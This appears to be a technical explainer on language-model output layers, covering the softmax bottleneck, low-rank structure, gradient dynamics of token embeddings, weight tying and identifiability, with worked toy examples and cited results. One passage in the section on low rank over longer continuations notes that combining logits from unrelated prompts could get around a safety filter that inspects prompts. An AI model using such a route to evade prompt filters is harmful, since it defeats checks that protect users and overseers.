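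Several checks suggested that the mixture improved predictions because of its higher rank. Going from 3 softmaxes to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered the perplexity from 58.6 to 56.0. A version that averaged the context vectors before the softmax had a rank of only 280 and a perplexity of 57.6. In models that predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for the limit to matter, the mixture brought no improvement. This is fairly good evidence that the bottleneck hurt models with a d of a few hundred.

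The mixture of softmaxes made training two to three times slower in most settings, and it didn't become standard. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that even new architectures end in one matrix and one softmax. Luo and colleagues retested a mixture of two softmaxes in transformers with 142 million parameters. Compared with an ordinary softmax, it raised the loss on held-out text by 0.017 in one set of runs and 0.024 in another, trained 27% more slowly and needed 68% more memory. But it did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Luo and colleagues didn't tune the method and used 2 softmaxes where Yang and colleagues had used 15, so their result doesn't settle whether a mixture could help a modern transformer.

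### What two dimensions can do

The limit applies to whole probability distributions. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size if only the most likely token matters.

The V unembedding vectors can lie at different points on a circle of radius 1. The model then predicts token y with a context embedding that points at y's vector, λ = αγ(y), where α is a positive number. The logit of y is α, and a token at an angle θ from y has the smaller logit α cos θ. When α is close to 0, every token has a probability close to 1/V. As α grows, the gap between y's logit and each of the others grows without limit, and the probability of y rises continuously towards 1, taking every value between 1/V and 1. The most likely token of any distribution has a probability of at least 1/V, so the model can match that token and its probability as closely as we like in every context.

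The toy model's four vectors lie on a circle too, with radius 1.41, and each of the four words can come first.

This construction would be impractical for a real language model. With 32,000 tokens evenly spaced on the circle, neighbouring vectors are 0.0002 radians apart, and a probability of 0.99 requires an α of about 274 million. The top two logits are then also about 274 million but differ by only 5.3. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 32 apart, so rounding would erase the difference. Each top token would also have the same runners-up in every context, because they are always its neighbours on the circle.

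Sampling requires good probabilities for more than one token. To give m tokens the right odds relative to each other, λ must satisfy m − 1 linear equations, one for the log-odds of each remaining token against the first. Since λ has d components, a solution generally exists for m up to d + 1. Keeping the probabilities of the other V − m tokens low at the same time is harder. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random unembedding matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for fairly large m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper bound on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify.

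If the top of the distribution is accurate, the errors are in the tail. Programs that generate text often discard the tail before sampling, usually by dropping every token whose probability is below some threshold. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out that no threshold can remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability. It proposes using the unembedding matrix to work out which tokens' probabilities the bottleneck may have distorted.

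### Tokens that can never rank first

If we add a fifth token, "friend", to the toy model with the vector (0, 0), its logit is 0 in every context. The other four vectors add up to (0, 0), so their logits add up to 0, and at least one of them is positive unless λ is (0, 0). "Friend" can therefore never rank strictly first. It can only tie for first, when λ = (0, 0) and all five tokens have a probability of 0.2. After "Long live the", its probability is 0.126, which ranks third behind "king" at 0.563 and "queen" at 0.207.

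The vector for "friend" lies inside the square formed by the other four, so its logit can never exceed the largest of theirs. The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Such a vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

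Adding a third dimension would let the model give "friend" a high probability, but a better network for computing λ(x) would not. Suppose the unembedding vector for "friend" is (0, 0, 1) and the other four vectors have a third coordinate of 0. The context embedding (0, 0, 5) then gives "friend" a probability of 0.974.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, drew attention to this problem in language models. In their example, if the vector for "America" lies inside the hull, the model can't give the word a high probability even after "the United States of". They found signs of this in small recurrent models, but the effect began to fade as d rose to 200.

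In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test of whether a token can rank first. Token z can do so if some λ satisfies λ·(γ(z) − γ(y)) > 0 for every other token y, and standard optimisation software can find such a λ or prove that there is none. This is slow for a whole vocabulary, so they tried a quick search first. The search starts at λ = γ(z). If another token y ranks first, it reflects λ across the boundary where y and z tie, and tries again. In the language models they tested, the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

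None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never rank first, but 13 of 143 translation models did. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found no such tokens in two more language models.

These models are all small by today's standards, but greater width should make the problem even rarer. For random matrices with 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect it to disappear once d is above about 30.

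The full ranking of tokens is much more restricted than the choice of first token. Four unembedding vectors in two dimensions can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible orders. The original toy model can produce only 8, because the token at the corner opposite the first-ranked token always ranks last, as "reine" does when "king" is first.

### Does the limit matter in practice?

Qwen3-8B's d is ten times that of Yang and colleagues' ordinary softmax model, but its vocabulary is fifteen times as large. Whether d is too small depends on the rank needed to represent real next-token distributions.

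Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how well a limited rank can fit empirical next-token distributions. For a string in the training data, this distribution gives the share of the string's occurrences that each token follows. Izzo computed it for about 84,000 strings from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters). Most long strings in the Pile occur only once, so a plain random sample would have provided little information, and Izzo instead sampled evenly across groups of strings with different lengths and frequencies.

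The trained models matched the empirical distributions almost perfectly for about 20% of the strings and missed many others by a wide margin. To test whether the narrow output layer was responsible, Izzo replaced the transformer with freely adjustable context vectors, one for each string, and trained them together with an unembedding vector for each token to fit the empirical distributions. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit was far closer than that of even the largest trained models. On this sample, something other than the rank limit must explain most of the models' error.

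Izzo's main caveat is that the sample is small. The free vectors had to fit only 84,000 distributions, while the Pythia models made about 300 billion predictions during training. The strings in the sample occur about 254 billion times in total, so the distributions summarise a lot of text, but it is an open question whether the fit would hold with many more strings.

The result also calls for caution because the context vectors alone contain 215 million free numbers, which no network had to compute from the text. Many long strings have only one continuation in the data, and the circle construction shows that two dimensions are enough for distributions like that. Strings with many plausible continuations are harder, and Izzo found that trained models do poorly on these even when the strings are frequent. The experiment is good evidence that the rank limit isn't what restricts the Pythia models'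 performance on these strings, but it doesn't establish the rank of English.

### Low rank over longer continuations

Yang and colleagues' limit applies to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found low rank in longer continuations too, although the width of the output layer doesn't guarantee it there.

Their table has a row for each "history", a piece of text such as a prompt. It has a column for each combination of a "future", a piece of text that might follow, and a next token. Each cell contains the log-probability of that token after the history and the future, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The columns for a single future have a rank of at most d. Each additional future gives different context embeddings, so its columns can increase the table's rank by up to d. With d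 in the thousands, a handful of futures could bring a table of 10,000 histories to its maximum rank.

Golowich and colleagues built such tables for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. To keep the tables manageable, they usually included only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. They looked for the best approximation of each rank. For OLMo-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, the error fell as the rank rose from 5 to 500, following a power law. Tables with up to 16 times fewer entries gave similar curves. The pattern is absent from an untrained model and appears early in training.

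The table is only approximately low rank. If we split it into independent patterns and order them by size, the size of the r-th pattern in OLMo-7b is roughly proportional to 1/r^0.536, so the hundredth pattern is still about a twelfth as large as the first.

The approximation is good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then queried the model only on those other prompts, combined the logits with the same weights, and got coherent continuations of the original prompt. Someone could use this to get around a safety filter that inspects prompts.

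### Two output layers from 2026

Luo and colleagues' onóna is a variation on the mixture of softmaxes. It uses one context vector with two unembedding matrices and takes a weighted average of the two resulting distributions. The weights depend only on the last token of the context, so the program can compute them in advance for every token in the vocabulary. The average of the two matrices also serves as the input embedding table.

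They compared onóna with a standard output layer in four architectures at three sizes, from 142 million to about 1 billion parameters. Onóna lowered the loss on held-out text in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For an ordinary transformer, it lowered the loss by 0.029 at the smallest size and 0.009 at the largest. The exception was the largest mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only part of its parameters for each token), where the loss was 0.027 higher with onóna. In the smallest ordinary transformer, onóna reduced training speed by about 30% and nearly doubled the memory required.

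For a 330-million-parameter model, Luo and colleagues used roughly the same extra computation to add four layers instead. This lowered the loss from 2.643 to 2.626, compared with 2.633 for onóna, so the extra layers were the better use of the computation. The main experiments used one training run per model, and Luo and colleagues don't claim that higher rank explains the gains.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) builds on the repetition in text. In a popular training dataset, about 60% of tokens have already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. The paper's model keeps the standard output layer and adds a second one that points at earlier positions in the text.

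The second layer uses queries and keys, like an attention head, to give each position so far a weight. A token's copy probability is the sum of the weights at all positions where it occurs. If a name occurs three times, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its copy probability is 0.8. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two layers' distributions:

P(y | x) = (1 − w) P_standard(y | x) + w P_copy(y | x)

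The standard layer sets w by scoring an extra "copy" token that never appears in text. The probability of this token determines how much the model copies. If nothing in the context fits, the copy layer can return the prediction to the standard layer. The copy layer's keys come from the current text, so it has no fixed table of token vectors and the rank proof doesn't apply to it.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the new models reached the final loss of ordinary transformers with full attention 1.25 times faster, with about 3% more computation. Their average score on seven standard benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 63.1%. After fine-tuning on instructions, their average score on maths, coding and instruction-following tests rose from 24.2% to 26.4%.

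The gains were much larger for models whose attention layers cover only the last 256 tokens. One such model's score at finding a seven-digit number hidden in a long text rose from 14.3 to 99.4, because the copy layer has access to the whole text. The models also got better at predicting tokens they don't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to a better path for the training signal, and less to the wider range of distributions the model can express.

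## How training shapes the two sets of vectors

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to lower the loss. At a position where the next token is y, the loss is

L = −log P(y | x) = A(λ) − λ·γ(y)

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero if the model gave y a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the loss after "Long live the" is 0.440 if the next word is "king" and 1.440 if it is "queen".

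### The two gradients

Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each number in the model (the gradient) and moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the context embedding, we need the gradient of A(λ), which is the average unembedding vector:

∂A/∂λ = Σ exp(λ·γ(y′)) γ(y′) / Σ exp(λ·γ(y′)) = Σ P(y′ | x) γ(y′)

The gradient of λ·γ(y) is just γ(y), so

∂L/∂λ = Σ P(y′ | x) γ(y′) − γ(y)

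Gradient descent moves the context embedding λ towards the unembedding vector of the actual next token and away from the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If the two are equal, λ doesn't change.

In the toy model the average vector is (−0.462, −0.762). If the text continues with "queen", whose vector is (1, −1), gradient descent moves λ along (1.462, −0.238), which is mostly in the female direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, λ goes from (−0.5, −1) to (−0.354, −1.024), and the probability of "queen" rises from 0.237 to 0.292. The probability of "reine" also rises, from 0.032 to 0.038, although the word didn't occur. Moving λ towards one token's vector tends to raise the probability of other tokens whose vectors lie in a similar direction.

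Gradient descent can't apply this step directly, because the model doesn't store λ. Instead, backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, passes the gradient for λ back through the final normalisation and the layers, and gradient descent adjusts their parameters.

The gradient for the vector of any token z is a multiple of λ:

∂L/∂γ(z) = (P(z | x) − 1) λ if z is the observed token, and P(z | x) λ otherwise

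When "queen" comes next, the four unembedding vectors move as follows, before multiplication by the learning rate:

| Token | Multiple of λ | Move |
|---|---|---|
| king | −0.644 | (0.322, 0.644) |
| queen | +0.763 | (−0.382, −0.763) |
| roi | −0.087 | (0.044, 0.087) |
| reine | −0.032 | (0.016, 0.032) |

The vector for "queen" moves towards the context embedding, and the other three move away from it in proportion to the probabilities the model gave their tokens. The four multiples of the context embedding that are added to the vectors sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one.

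### Similar contexts, similar vectors

After training, a token's unembedding vector is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of context embeddings from the whole training run. Training adds the embeddings of contexts that the token followed and subtracts those of contexts where the model assigned the token probability but a different one came next. Two tokens that follow the same contexts accumulate nearly the same sum, so their vectors end up close together even if their spellings differ, as with "king" and "queen".

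Early in training, a rare token's unembedding vector is pushed away from context embeddings more than it is pulled toward them. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and one of them occurs once in a million positions. Predictions are close to uniform at first, so that token gets a probability of about 0.00002 at every position. Over a million positions, the pushes add up to about 20 times a typical context embedding λ, while the single pull is about one times λ. Training therefore moves the vectors of rare tokens away from what the context embeddings have in common, until the tokens' average probabilities have fallen to their actual frequencies.

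The lengths of trained vectors also depend on token frequency. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted these lengths for OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after 20 billion tokens of training. The unembedding vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, but shorter for the most frequent tokens. The input embeddings had hardly changed in length since training began.

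### Crowding

In 2019 researchers noticed that trained token vectors cluster in a narrow cone on one side of the origin. Later work traced most of this clustering to a shift that all the vectors share. The usual explanation was that each training step moves every token's vector except the observed token's away from λ, so the vectors drift in the same direction.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this explanation is incomplete. The moves in the table above add up to zero, so under plain gradient descent the average of all the unembedding vectors never changes. But developers usually use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. For token vectors this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another,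 Adam enlarges its steps by a factor of about 100 relative to the other's. If "roi" and "reine" are rare and Adam doubles their steps, the moves in the table add up to (0.06, 0.12) instead of zero, and the average vector drifts away from the context embeddings.

Their remedy, Coupled Adam, uses the same divisor for all tokens, the square root of the squared-gradient average over the vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the length of the average vector from 82% of a typical vector's length to 3%, and the loss from 3.03 to 2.97. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, it raised the loss by about 0.015 with a standard amount of data and lowered it by 0.001 to 0.002 with four times as much. Each setting was run only once, so those last differences could be noise.

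One would expect small effects on the loss, because adding the same vector to every token vector doesn't change any probability. But crowding matters when comparing token vectors by the angles between them, since a large shared component makes all words look alike. In the small model, Coupled Adam raised the correlation between these angles and human judgements of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57. The drift can also destabilise training through rounding errors, as described above. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that penalising the squared length of the average vector counters this instability about as well as subtracting the average after every step, whether or not the model shares one table between input and output.

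### Why concepts might become directions

In the toy model, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is the same as the difference between those for "reine" and "roi". We chose those numbers, but in trained models, too, pairs of words that differ in the same single concept have roughly parallel differences. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cross-entropy loss and gradient descent together favour this arrangement, whatever network computes λ.

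The analysis starts from a simplified model of language. There are m yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal or whether it is male, and each token corresponds to exactly one combination of answers. A context settles some of these answers and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male. The probability of each token depends only on the answers the context has settled.

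Suppose first that gender is independent of all the other concepts. In every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then the same as those of "reine" against "roi". If the trained model has these log-odds right,

λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(reine) − γ(roi))

for all such contexts. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every λ(x) can differ only in directions that none of these context embeddings uses. Apart from those directions, the two differences are the same vector.

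Jiang and colleagues consider this condition too strict for real language, where concepts depend on one another. Their main argument therefore uses contexts that settle the concept. After a context that demands a female word, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax can't produce a zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the logits. For each pair of words, with difference vector Δ, they reduce the problem to minimising

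exp(−Δ·λ₁) + exp(Δ·λ₀)

where λ₁ belongs to a context that demands the female word and λ₀ to one that demands the male word. This is the loss of a two-way classifier. A known theorem about gradient descent on such losses states that Δ grows forever and that its direction converges to the one that separates λ₁ from λ₀ with the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so every pair of words converges to it.

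For example, let λ₁ = (1, −1) and λ₀ = (−1, −1). The direction with the widest margin is (1, 0). Suppose one pair starts with a difference of (0.5, 0.8) and another with a difference of (0.5, −0.8). The angle between these differences is 116 degrees. With very small steps, by the time their first coordinates have grown to 3, their second coordinates have shrunk to 0.07 and −0.07, and the angle is less than 3 degrees.

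If training also changes the context embeddings, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference λ₁ − λ₀ between the contexts converges to the same direction as the differences between the words' vectors. Unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. For example, if learning the tense of the next word doesn't affect the odds between "king" and "queen", then the change in λ that settles the tense must be perpendicular to the difference between those two words' vectors.

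The proofs of alignment cover only part of the training problem, in which two contexts settle a single concept and plain gradient descent minimizes an exponential loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran simulations with the full loss, training vectors to predict random sets of three to seven concepts with random dependencies. The vector differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more, where 1 means exactly parallel. Training with Adam gave a similar pattern.

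In Meta's LLaMA-2, differences between token vectors partly align when they represent the same concept and are almost perpendicular when they represent different concepts. To test the prediction about contexts, the researchers took pairs of passages with the same content in two languages. The average difference between the context embeddings of French and Spanish passages aligned better with the token differences for matching language concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. All of these similarities were well below those in the simulations. Real models therefore show the pattern the theory predicts, but don't reach the perfect alignment it also predicts.

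Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a reason. They solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly for two concepts, shape and colour, and followed the cosine similarity between the shape difference among red objects and the shape difference among blue ones. Its final value is

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν measures how strongly the effect of shape depends on colour, relative to the effect of shape itself, in the inputs (ν_x) and in the training targets (ν_y). If both are 0.25, the similarity ends at 0.6. It reaches 1 only if ν_x or ν_y is zero. This network has a squared-error loss and no softmax, so the formula doesn't apply to unembedding vectors. But it shows that gradient descent can end with concept directions that are only roughly parallel when one concept's effect depends on another in both the inputs and the targets.

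### One table for input and output

Some models use a single table for input embeddings and unembedding vectors, a practice known as weight tying. Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model did so in 2007. The practice spread after two papers appeared in 2016, one by Press and Wolf and one by Inan, Khosravi and Socher. Both papers found that tying improved the predictions of recurrent networks and reduced the number of parameters. GPT-2 and BERT also use it.

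Tying the embedding and unembedding tables saves a larger share of parameters in small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two tables make up 73% of the parameters of Pythia-70M, an untied model, but only 9% of Pythia-2.8B.

Developers of recent open-weight models mostly decide by model size whether to use one table for both sets of vectors. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters use one table, and those with 8 billion or more use two. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied (one table) and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied (two tables). OLMo 3, from late 2025, has separate tables at every size.

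In a tied model, each row of the shared matrix receives gradients from two sources. The input side adjusts a row only when its token occurs in the context, and its gradient must first pass back through all the layers. The output side adjusts every row at every position. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B for 1,000 steps and found that about 70% of the gradient, measured by norm (vector length), came from the output side.

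When a model uses one table for both input and output, that table comes to resemble an unembedding matrix more than an input embedding table. OLMo-1B has a tied version, which shares one table, and an untied version, which has two. Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each of the untied model's tables to the tied model's table. After mapping, the average cosine similarity to the tied vectors was 0.72 for the unembedding table and 0.53 for the input table. The unembedding table was also the closer match when they compared a tied GPT-Neo model with an untied Pythia model.

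One experiment tested whether the imbalance causes the resemblance by training tied models with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and the similarity to the unembedding table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small, come from one run per setting, and brought no consistent gain on benchmarks.

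Some evidence suggests that tying makes the first layers' task harder, because they start from vectors that training has fitted to prediction. Whether this hurts the finished model is less clear, since later layers may compensate. The two OLMo-1B versions also had somewhat different training data, so differences between them may not come from tying alone. A practical argument for leaving large models untied is that a second table adds relatively few parameters.

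### Does the output layer waste the training signal?

During training, the gradient of the loss also passes through the unembedding matrix before it reaches the rest of the network. The gradient for the logits has V numbers, one per token. The number is P(z | x) − 1 for the observed token and P(z | x) for every other token. Backpropagation multiplies each number by its token's unembedding vector and adds up the results, which gives the d numbers of the gradient for λ. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi argue that compressing V numbers into d seriously slows training.

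In the toy model, the logit gradient for "queen" is (0.644, −0.763, 0.087, 0.032). Two dimensions can carry only part of it. The part that reaches λ has 74% of the gradient's length, and the part that does not reach λ has 67%. (The squares of these shares add up to 1 because the two parts are perpendicular.) The missing part would raise "queen" and "roi" and lower "king" and "reine" by equal amounts.

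Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on 10,000 web documents. The lost part had 95% to 99% of the full gradient's norm. Since the squared norms of the two parts add up to the squared norm of the full gradient, the part that gets through has 14% to 31% of the full norm, and its direction is only weakly related to the full gradient's.

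The paper illustrates the distortion with the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When "May" is the correct next token, the signal that reaches GPT-2's layers also favours other months, "Might" and "Must", and even "Mayhem". The same effect raised "reine" along with "queen" in the toy model.

To measure the effect on training, they built eight models with the same six-layer transformer of width 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters. They wrote the unembedding matrix as a product of two thinner matrices, which limits its rank to a chosen D, and trained each model on about 11 billion tokens. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss after 700 million tokens, 16 times sooner. The average score on six benchmarks rose with D, but most of the gain came early:

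| D | Average score |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% |
| 128 | 46.3% |
| 512 | 49.2% |
| 2,048 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 50.8% |

Another experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every text is one symbol repeated 64 times. The circle construction described earlier shows that a model with two dimensions could represent this language. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with d = 576 on 41 million tokens of it, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Larger vocabularies made the language harder to learn. With 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate they tried, and the model produced strings of mixed symbols.

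These results don't yet show that ordinary models lose anything useful. The gradient for λ is exact, and moving λ against it lowers the loss faster than any other small move of the same length. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach λ corresponds to changes in the logits that no move of λ could produce. In the toy model, raising the logits of "queen" and "roi" while lowering those of "king" and "reine" would break the equation P(king) × P(reine) = P(queen) × P(roi), which holds in every context. A different output layer might still provide a better direction for descent, because the gradient depends on how the model turns λ into logits. But the size of the missing part doesn't measure how much there is to gain.

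Another problem with the experiment that varies D is that lowering D does more than narrow the path for the gradient. It also limits which predictions the model can express and removes up to 200 million parameters. Godey and Artzi consider the difference in parameters too small to explain the gaps, but the limit on predictions is harder to rule out as an explanation.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects. In one version, the model kept its full unembedding matrix and updated it normally, but the gradient passed back to λ had a lower rank. In the other version, the matrix itself had the lower rank, as in Godey and Artzi's experiment. The models were tiny, with at most 2.26 million parameters. The table gives the increase in loss over normal training, averaged over five runs:

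| Width | Rank | Only the gradient restricted | Matrix restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

The narrower gradient alone causes less than half of the damage at half rank and about two thirds at an eighth of the rank, so Godey and Artzi's most restricted models may well have suffered from poor gradients. However, both versions of the experiment remove directions that normally reach λ, so neither shows that a normal model would learn faster if it received more directions.

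The part of the logit gradient that doesn't reach λ also affects training, because the update to the unembedding vectors uses all V numbers in the gradient. When Murugan removed that part from the update, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any other test on the smaller model.

Lack of data is a plausible alternative explanation for the model's failure on SpamLang. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol with the largest vocabulary, but these come in blocks of 64, so the model sees each symbol in only about five texts. Murugan trained a simple model without attention on a related task, in which the model must predict a fixed partner for each symbol. It learned every pair when each symbol had 128 separate one-symbol texts. Its accuracy was 27% when each symbol had two texts of 64 repetitions, which contain the same number of tokens. The task differs from SpamLang, where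 a transformer could learn to copy.

Attempts to recover the missing signal have also failed so far. Godey and Artzi tried three remedies that kept the output layer's design unchanged, and all of them slowed training. Murugan sent the missing part to earlier layers by several routes and found no reliable gain over normal training with a well-chosen learning rate. The compression is real, but there is only weak evidence that it holds back large models. Stronger evidence would be a model of realistic size that makes the same predictions from λ and learns faster when it gets a richer signal.

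### When learning attaches to particular tokens

The gradient for γ(z) pulls the observed token's unembedding vector towards the context embedding and pushes other tokens' vectors away, even when another token means the same thing as the observed one. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where this affects what a model learns from examples.

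A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. One can build it from a language model in two ways. An explicit reward model takes the vector that the network computes after reading the prompt and the response, and forms its dot product with one learned vector. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities:

reward = β log [P(response | prompt) / P₀(response | prompt)]

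where P₀ is the probability before training and β is a positive constant. Both types learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, with the same loss. Earlier work had found that implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately.

Razin and colleagues analysed a training step in which the context embeddings stay fixed. In an explicit reward model, the step's effect on the reward of a new response depends only on how similar the response's final vector is to those of the two training responses. In an implicit reward model, it also depends on whether the new response's tokens match theirs. If the preferred response contains "yes" where the new one has "sure", the step can lower the new response's reward, because raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "sure" in the same contexts.

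When each response is a single token, the loss depends on the log-odds of the preferred token against the rejected one, λ·(γ(preferred) − γ(rejected)), so gradient descent changes only the unembedding vectors of those two tokens. Tokens that never occur in the training pairs keep their initial vectors, so an implicit model gives any two of them the same reward however long it trains, and its accuracy on them stays at chance. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the network's vectors for the responses separate good responses from bad ones.

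The researchers then trained both types without holding any vectors fixed. The preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both types had perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught them the opposite preference for the new wording.

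With ordinary chat data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the gap was less extreme. Explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated responses, while implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but produced no correct routes itself.

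## What the probabilities determine about the vectors

The training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities they produce, and infinitely many sets of vectors produce the same probabilities. If two models make identical predictions, their vectors must share some properties but can differ in others, such as the angle between the directions that represent two concepts.

### Changing the coordinates without changing the predictions

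Take any invertible d-by-d matrix A and any vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and every context embedding λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logits are

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ·γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β

because A⁻ᵀ and A cancel in the dot product. The last term is the same for every token, so, as before, it doesn't affect the probabilities.

In the toy model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let β be zero. A adds the second coordinate of each token vector to its first. A⁻ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate of the context embedding λ from its second, so λ changes from (−0.5, −1) to (−0.5, −0.5).

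| Token | γ(y) | Aγ(y) | Logit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 1.5 |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | −1.5 |

The gender direction, "queen" minus "king", is (2, 0) in both versions. The language direction, "roi" minus "king", changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2), so the cosine of the angle between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.707. If A added a times the second coordinate instead, the cosine would be a/√(1 + a²), which can take any value between −1 and 1. Distances also change: "roi" was closer to "king" than to "queen", and is now closer to "queen".

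A model's probabilities therefore don't fix the raw cosine similarity between two directions. The next section describes an inner product that Park and colleagues proposed to address this. The probabilities do constrain which differences are parallel. If "reine" minus "roi" equals "queen" minus "king" before A is applied, it still does afterward, because A maps equal differences to equal differences.

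### Equal probabilities imply a linear map

Conversely, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* proves that if two models of the same width d give identical probabilities and meet a condition called diversity, an invertible matrix turns the context embeddings of one into those of the other. Diversity requires d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors (one token's unembedding vector minus the other's) are linearly independent in each model, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least d + 1 tokens.

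The proof starts from log-odds. If the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on the log-odds of any token a against any token b:

λ(x)·(γ(a) − γ(b)) = λ̃(x)·(γ̃(a) − γ̃(b))

where the tilde marks the second model. Write this equation for the d pairs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L and L̃. The d equations become Lᵀλ(x) = L̃ᵀλ̃(x). Since L̃ is invertible,

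λ̃(x) = L̃⁻ᵀLᵀλ(x)

The matrix L̃⁻ᵀLᵀ contains only token vectors, so it is the same for every context.

In the toy model, the log-odds after "Long live the" are −1 for "queen" against "king" and −2 for "roi" against "king". With the original unembedding differences, (2, 0) and (0, 2), the only context embedding that gives these log-odds is λ = (−0.5, −1). With the transformed differences, (2, 0) and (2, 2), the only one is λ = (−0.5, −0.5). If the vocabulary contained only "king" and "queen", there would be one equation for the two coordinates of λ, and the second could be anything.

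The theorem's original form allows one matrix for the context embeddings and an unrelated one for the token vectors. In Marconato and colleagues' version, if the context embeddings also span all d dimensions, the token differences must transform by the inverse transpose of the context embeddings' matrix. Only the A and β above can then vary.

With tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the diversity condition is easy to satisfy, but it can hold by a narrow margin. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a dozen directions barely affect the logits, so the probabilities constrain the coordinates along them very little.

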